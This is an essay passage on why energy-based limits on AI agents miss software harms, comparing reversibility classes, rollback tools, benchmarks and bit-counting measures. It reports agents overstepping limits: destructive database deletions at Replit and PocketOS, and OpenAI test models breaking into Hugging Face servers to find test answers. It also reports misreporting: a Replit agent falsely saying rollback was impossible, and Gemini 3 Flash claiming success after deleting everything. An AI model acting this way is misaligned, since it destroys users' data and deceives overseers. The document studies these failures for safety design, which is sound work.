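A falling vase releases at least a few joules, but most AI agents in use in 2026 never touch an object. They run code, call other programs and send messages. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, none of which depends on how much energy an agent uses. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through the company's Claude models, nearly half of them in software engineering. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which takes hardly any energy. Claude classified the actions one at a time, so the figure leaves out harm that builds up over several steps.

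### Four commands

Suppose an agent can delete the only copy of a one-terabyte database or publish ten megabytes of private medical records covering 10,000 patients. It can also open a dam's gates, releasing 100 million tonnes of water that drops 50 metres on average, or cut a power grid's ten-gigawatt supply for an hour. The energy rule again has a limit of one million joules.

| Command | Energy affected, in joules | Energy rule |
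|---|---|---|
| Deleting the database | At most about 5,000 | Allowed |
| Publishing the records | About 100 for each download | Allowed up to 10,000 downloads |
| Opening the dam's gates | 49,000,000,000,000 | Forbidden |
| Switching off the grid | 36,000,000,000,000 | Forbidden |

Overwriting the whole terabyte would take the 5,000 joules, but an ordinary deletion only marks the space as free and takes far less. Enough downloads of the medical records would reach the limit, but so would enough downloads of ten megabytes of holiday photographs.

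A cap on the agent's own energy use would barely distinguish the four commands, since a language model might use about a thousand joules to compose any of them. Hobson's rule forbids the last two because it counts energy that other machines release or withhold later, as it does with the hacked nuclear weapons. For the same reason, the rule would also forbid an agent from switching the grid back on after a blackout, and it may forbid an emergency shutdown at a reactor.

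### What the agent has to foresee

The rule doesn't forbid opening the gates unless the agent can predict the flood. The agent may see only a command that sets "output 7" to 1. To predict the flood, it has to know that output 7 controls a real gate, not a simulated one, how much water is behind the gate, how far the water will fall, and how soon an operator would close the gate.

Averaging over what the agent doesn't know makes the rule either too strict or too lax. Opening the gates could release 49 trillion joules, so the expected energy stays below the limit only if the agent thinks the chance that the command controls a real gate is less than one in 49 million. If the agent took such small chances seriously, it could hardly change any unfamiliar setting. If it never thought of a dam, it would give the command a score of zero and open the gates.

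Labels on software tools don't supply the missing knowledge. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the labels in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools. A label can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or able to reach outside systems. The specification treats the labels as advisory, and none gives a figure in joules.

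An agent that understands people could trace the effects of the deletion and the publication further, which would bring both under the rule. Suppose the database belongs to a car-rental firm, and losing it keeps 100 cars parked that would each have burned ten litres of petrol, or 32 billion joules in total. Suppose also that one of the patients has to move house to escape a stalker who found her address in the records, and the removal van burns 50 litres, or 1.6 billion joules. The rule would then forbid both commands, but it would also forbid the agent to recommend a bus to the car-rental customers or to help somebody find a new flat. As with the deciding voter's breakfast, the energy that triggers the rule has little to do with why the effect is harmful.

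### Three incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted data from a live database. An energy measure would have registered nothing unusual. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). The agent told Lemkin, the user, that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Replit then separated the databases used for development from those that customers rely on, and improved its rollback system.

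A rule based on reversibility depends on what the agent believes can be undone, and this agent wrongly believed that a rollback was impossible. It formed this belief after the deletion. If it had believed this beforehand, the belief would have counted against deleting. But if an agent believed in a backup that did not exist, the same rule would allow a permanent loss.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, and the backups stored on the same system. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. A ten-watt disk would use 90 joules in nine seconds. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, said Railway had since restored all of the customer's data.

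When PocketOS lost its database, Railway let users reverse a deletion made through its website for 48 hours, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once, with no undo. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that both can now be reversed for 48 hours. The same command therefore became reversible while using practically the same energy. Hobson's longer sketch of reversibility, in the thread under Armstrong's post, allows for this kind of safeguard, since he suggested that a human might press a reverse button.

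The third incident involved more copying than destruction. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said that the models were looking for the solutions to the test they had been given. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's later technical report, says that the models could run their own code on 41 live servers and had full control of at least one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI also found that the models had used four accounts on other services, two of them only to read.

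A company can replace credentials and rebuild servers after an intrusion, but nobody can make copied data secret again. Copying the data would have added almost nothing to an energy measure. Running the models would have added a good deal. For example, 100 chips using 1,000 watts each use 8.6 billion joules in a day. But an authorised test of the same length would have used as much, so nobody could have detected the intrusion from the energy reading.

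### Benchmarks that count unauthorised changes

Researchers who test software agents usually check what changed and who allowed it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 simulated office tasks with a program that checks the final state for changes the user had not authorised. Across 11 leading models, such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, which a test of the goal alone would have passed. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it still averaged 8.4% in tasks where the trap was in how the records or tools were connected.

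These rates depend on how many traps the designers built in, so they do not predict how often an agent would cause damage in an ordinary office. But they show that finishing the task and leaving everything else alone are separate skills.

Other tests check whether an agent stops to ask for confirmation. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting every file and folder in a directory. The model Gemini 3 Flash carried them out without asking, deleted the archive it had just made, and reported success. In another case, only a simulated lack of funds stopped a transfer of five million dollars, and such limits can make an agent look more careful than it is.

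*The Memory Trap* (2026) tests how an agent's memory of earlier work affects this caution. The agent first completes a harmless scripted task, such as a file clean-up, that encourages a habit suited to that task. The researchers then load the memory into a new session with a different job, such as changing a payment. They record whether the agent takes an irreversible action without asking the user or running a check that would reveal a problem. The right behaviour is the same with or without the memory, so any increase in harmful actions comes from the memory. They found that it can cause such increases.

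Some agents treat reversible actions differently. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents received incomplete results from their tools, so acting at once risked choosing the wrong record. When the requested action could be undone, four of the 13 agents acted more often in one condition, by 21 to 44 percentage points. With an irreversible action, one model often mentioned the other matching record in its final message, but only after the cancellation had gone through, when the user could no longer prevent a mistake.

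Asking for confirmation also burdens users. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not stopped paying attention. But a deletion that takes nine seconds can finish before the user interrupts it.

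### Measuring how far an action can be undone

A more direct substitute for energy is a measure of what it would take to put things right. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes:

- R0 has no outside effect.
- R1 allows exact restoration.
- R2 allows compensation at a known and limited cost.
- R3 requires a human, an outside process or unlimited effort.
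- R4 is irreversible.

Their system asks for approval by default at R2 and above. An earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a complete record of it, there is authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Publishing the patients' records is therefore R4, even if the agent deletes the file a minute later.

They applied the classes to 536 tools with help from AI, and put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, also with help from AI, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 higher. The disagreements were often about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which meters don't measure.

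*POLAR* (2026) uses a graded score instead. It searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse a tool call, and blocks calls that are hard to reverse. Where an action can only be compensated for, that step scores

φ = w(1 − ℓ)

Here w is the weight given to the recorded link between the action and its remedy, and ℓ is the weight of what the remedy fails to restore. For example, if w is 0.9 and cancelling a booking loses a fee with ℓ = 0.2, φ is 0.72. An action that uses something up irreversibly, or has an effect outside the system, scores zero. Someone has to choose the weights, but the people who run a booking system can do so in advance.

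Engineers can also make more actions reversible. *Cordon* (2026) holds an agent's changes in a temporary state and can discard them as a group. Its median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's working context and its environment to an earlier point, but keeps a record of the failed attempt for the agent to use.

Effects outside the computer are harder to reverse. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that outside services offer an undo routine for each request and state its conditions. A service might be able to undo an action only for a limited time, undo it without refunding the payment, or not undo it at all. If one request sets off others, the earliest deadline applies to the whole chain. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the capability researchers had built least, and noted that two well-known benchmarks check whether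 an action was correct but not whether a wrong one could be undone.

Undoing an agent's action can itself cause a side effect. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then added to a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later work in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's, but when both had edited the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged for a human to resolve. In a database, removing a table the agent had created made the database look as it had at the start, but also removed a row somebody had since added.

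The baseline problem arises here too. The saved copy records the world as it was when the agent started, but under the inaction baseline the colleague's later paragraph would still be there. A measure that rewarded the agent for restoring the saved copy would reward it for deleting that paragraph.

### Counting bits instead of joules

Since software consists of stored bits, a designer might try to keep the simplicity of the energy rule and change the unit. One way to write such a measure is

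D = Σᵢ |bᵢ(action) − bᵢ(nothing)|

where bᵢ is the value, 0 or 1, of the i-th stored bit after the agent acts or does nothing. This avoids part of the difficulty that chaos creates for counting atoms, because computers correct small disturbances. A sneeze eventually moves every air molecule in the room, but it doesn't rewrite the disk on the desk.

The measure still ranks harms badly. Suppose an agent reformats a full one-terabyte disk by writing zeros over it, at the owner's request, and the owner has a backup. If half the bits were ones, D is four trillion, but nobody has lost anything. Suppose the agent instead changes one patient's record from "allergic to penicillin" to "not allergic". If the hospital stores this as a single yes-or-no value, D is 1, but the next prescription could kill the patient. A limit high enough to allow the reformat would also let the agent change the allergy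 entry of every person on Earth. A penalty has the same problem, because at any positive weight it is four trillion times larger for the reformat.

D also depends on how the computer stores data. A quick reformat rewrites little more than the disk's index, so it changes far fewer bits than a full reformat, even though every file disappears from the owner's view. If the disk is encrypted, overwriting the only copy of a 256-bit key with zeros changes about 128 bits and makes the whole terabyte unreadable.

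Counting the information lost would fix one of these errors. In the notation used for the pack of cards, the loss is

L = H(X | Y)

where X is the data before the action and Y is everything that survives it, including backups. Reformatting the backed-up disk now scores zero. But destroying the key scores at most 256 bits, because the encrypted data survive and the key is all that anyone would need to read them. The allergy entry still scores at most one bit, and less if the patient's doctor has a note of it. Erasing a terabyte of static from a broken sensor scores eight trillion, though nobody would miss it. Publishing the medical records scores zero, because the hospital still has them all.

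A hospital could give the allergy entry a very large weight, as Krakovna suggested for valuable states. The patient's protection would then come from the weight, which would work just as well if the designer counted records instead of bits.

An unweighted count can still serve as an alarm. If a clerk asks an agent to correct one address and the agent is about to change 10,000 records, the mismatch is a good reason to stop, and a program can detect it without knowing what any record means. The alarm would not go off if the agent changed one patient's allergy entry instead of the address, because the number of changes would still match the request.
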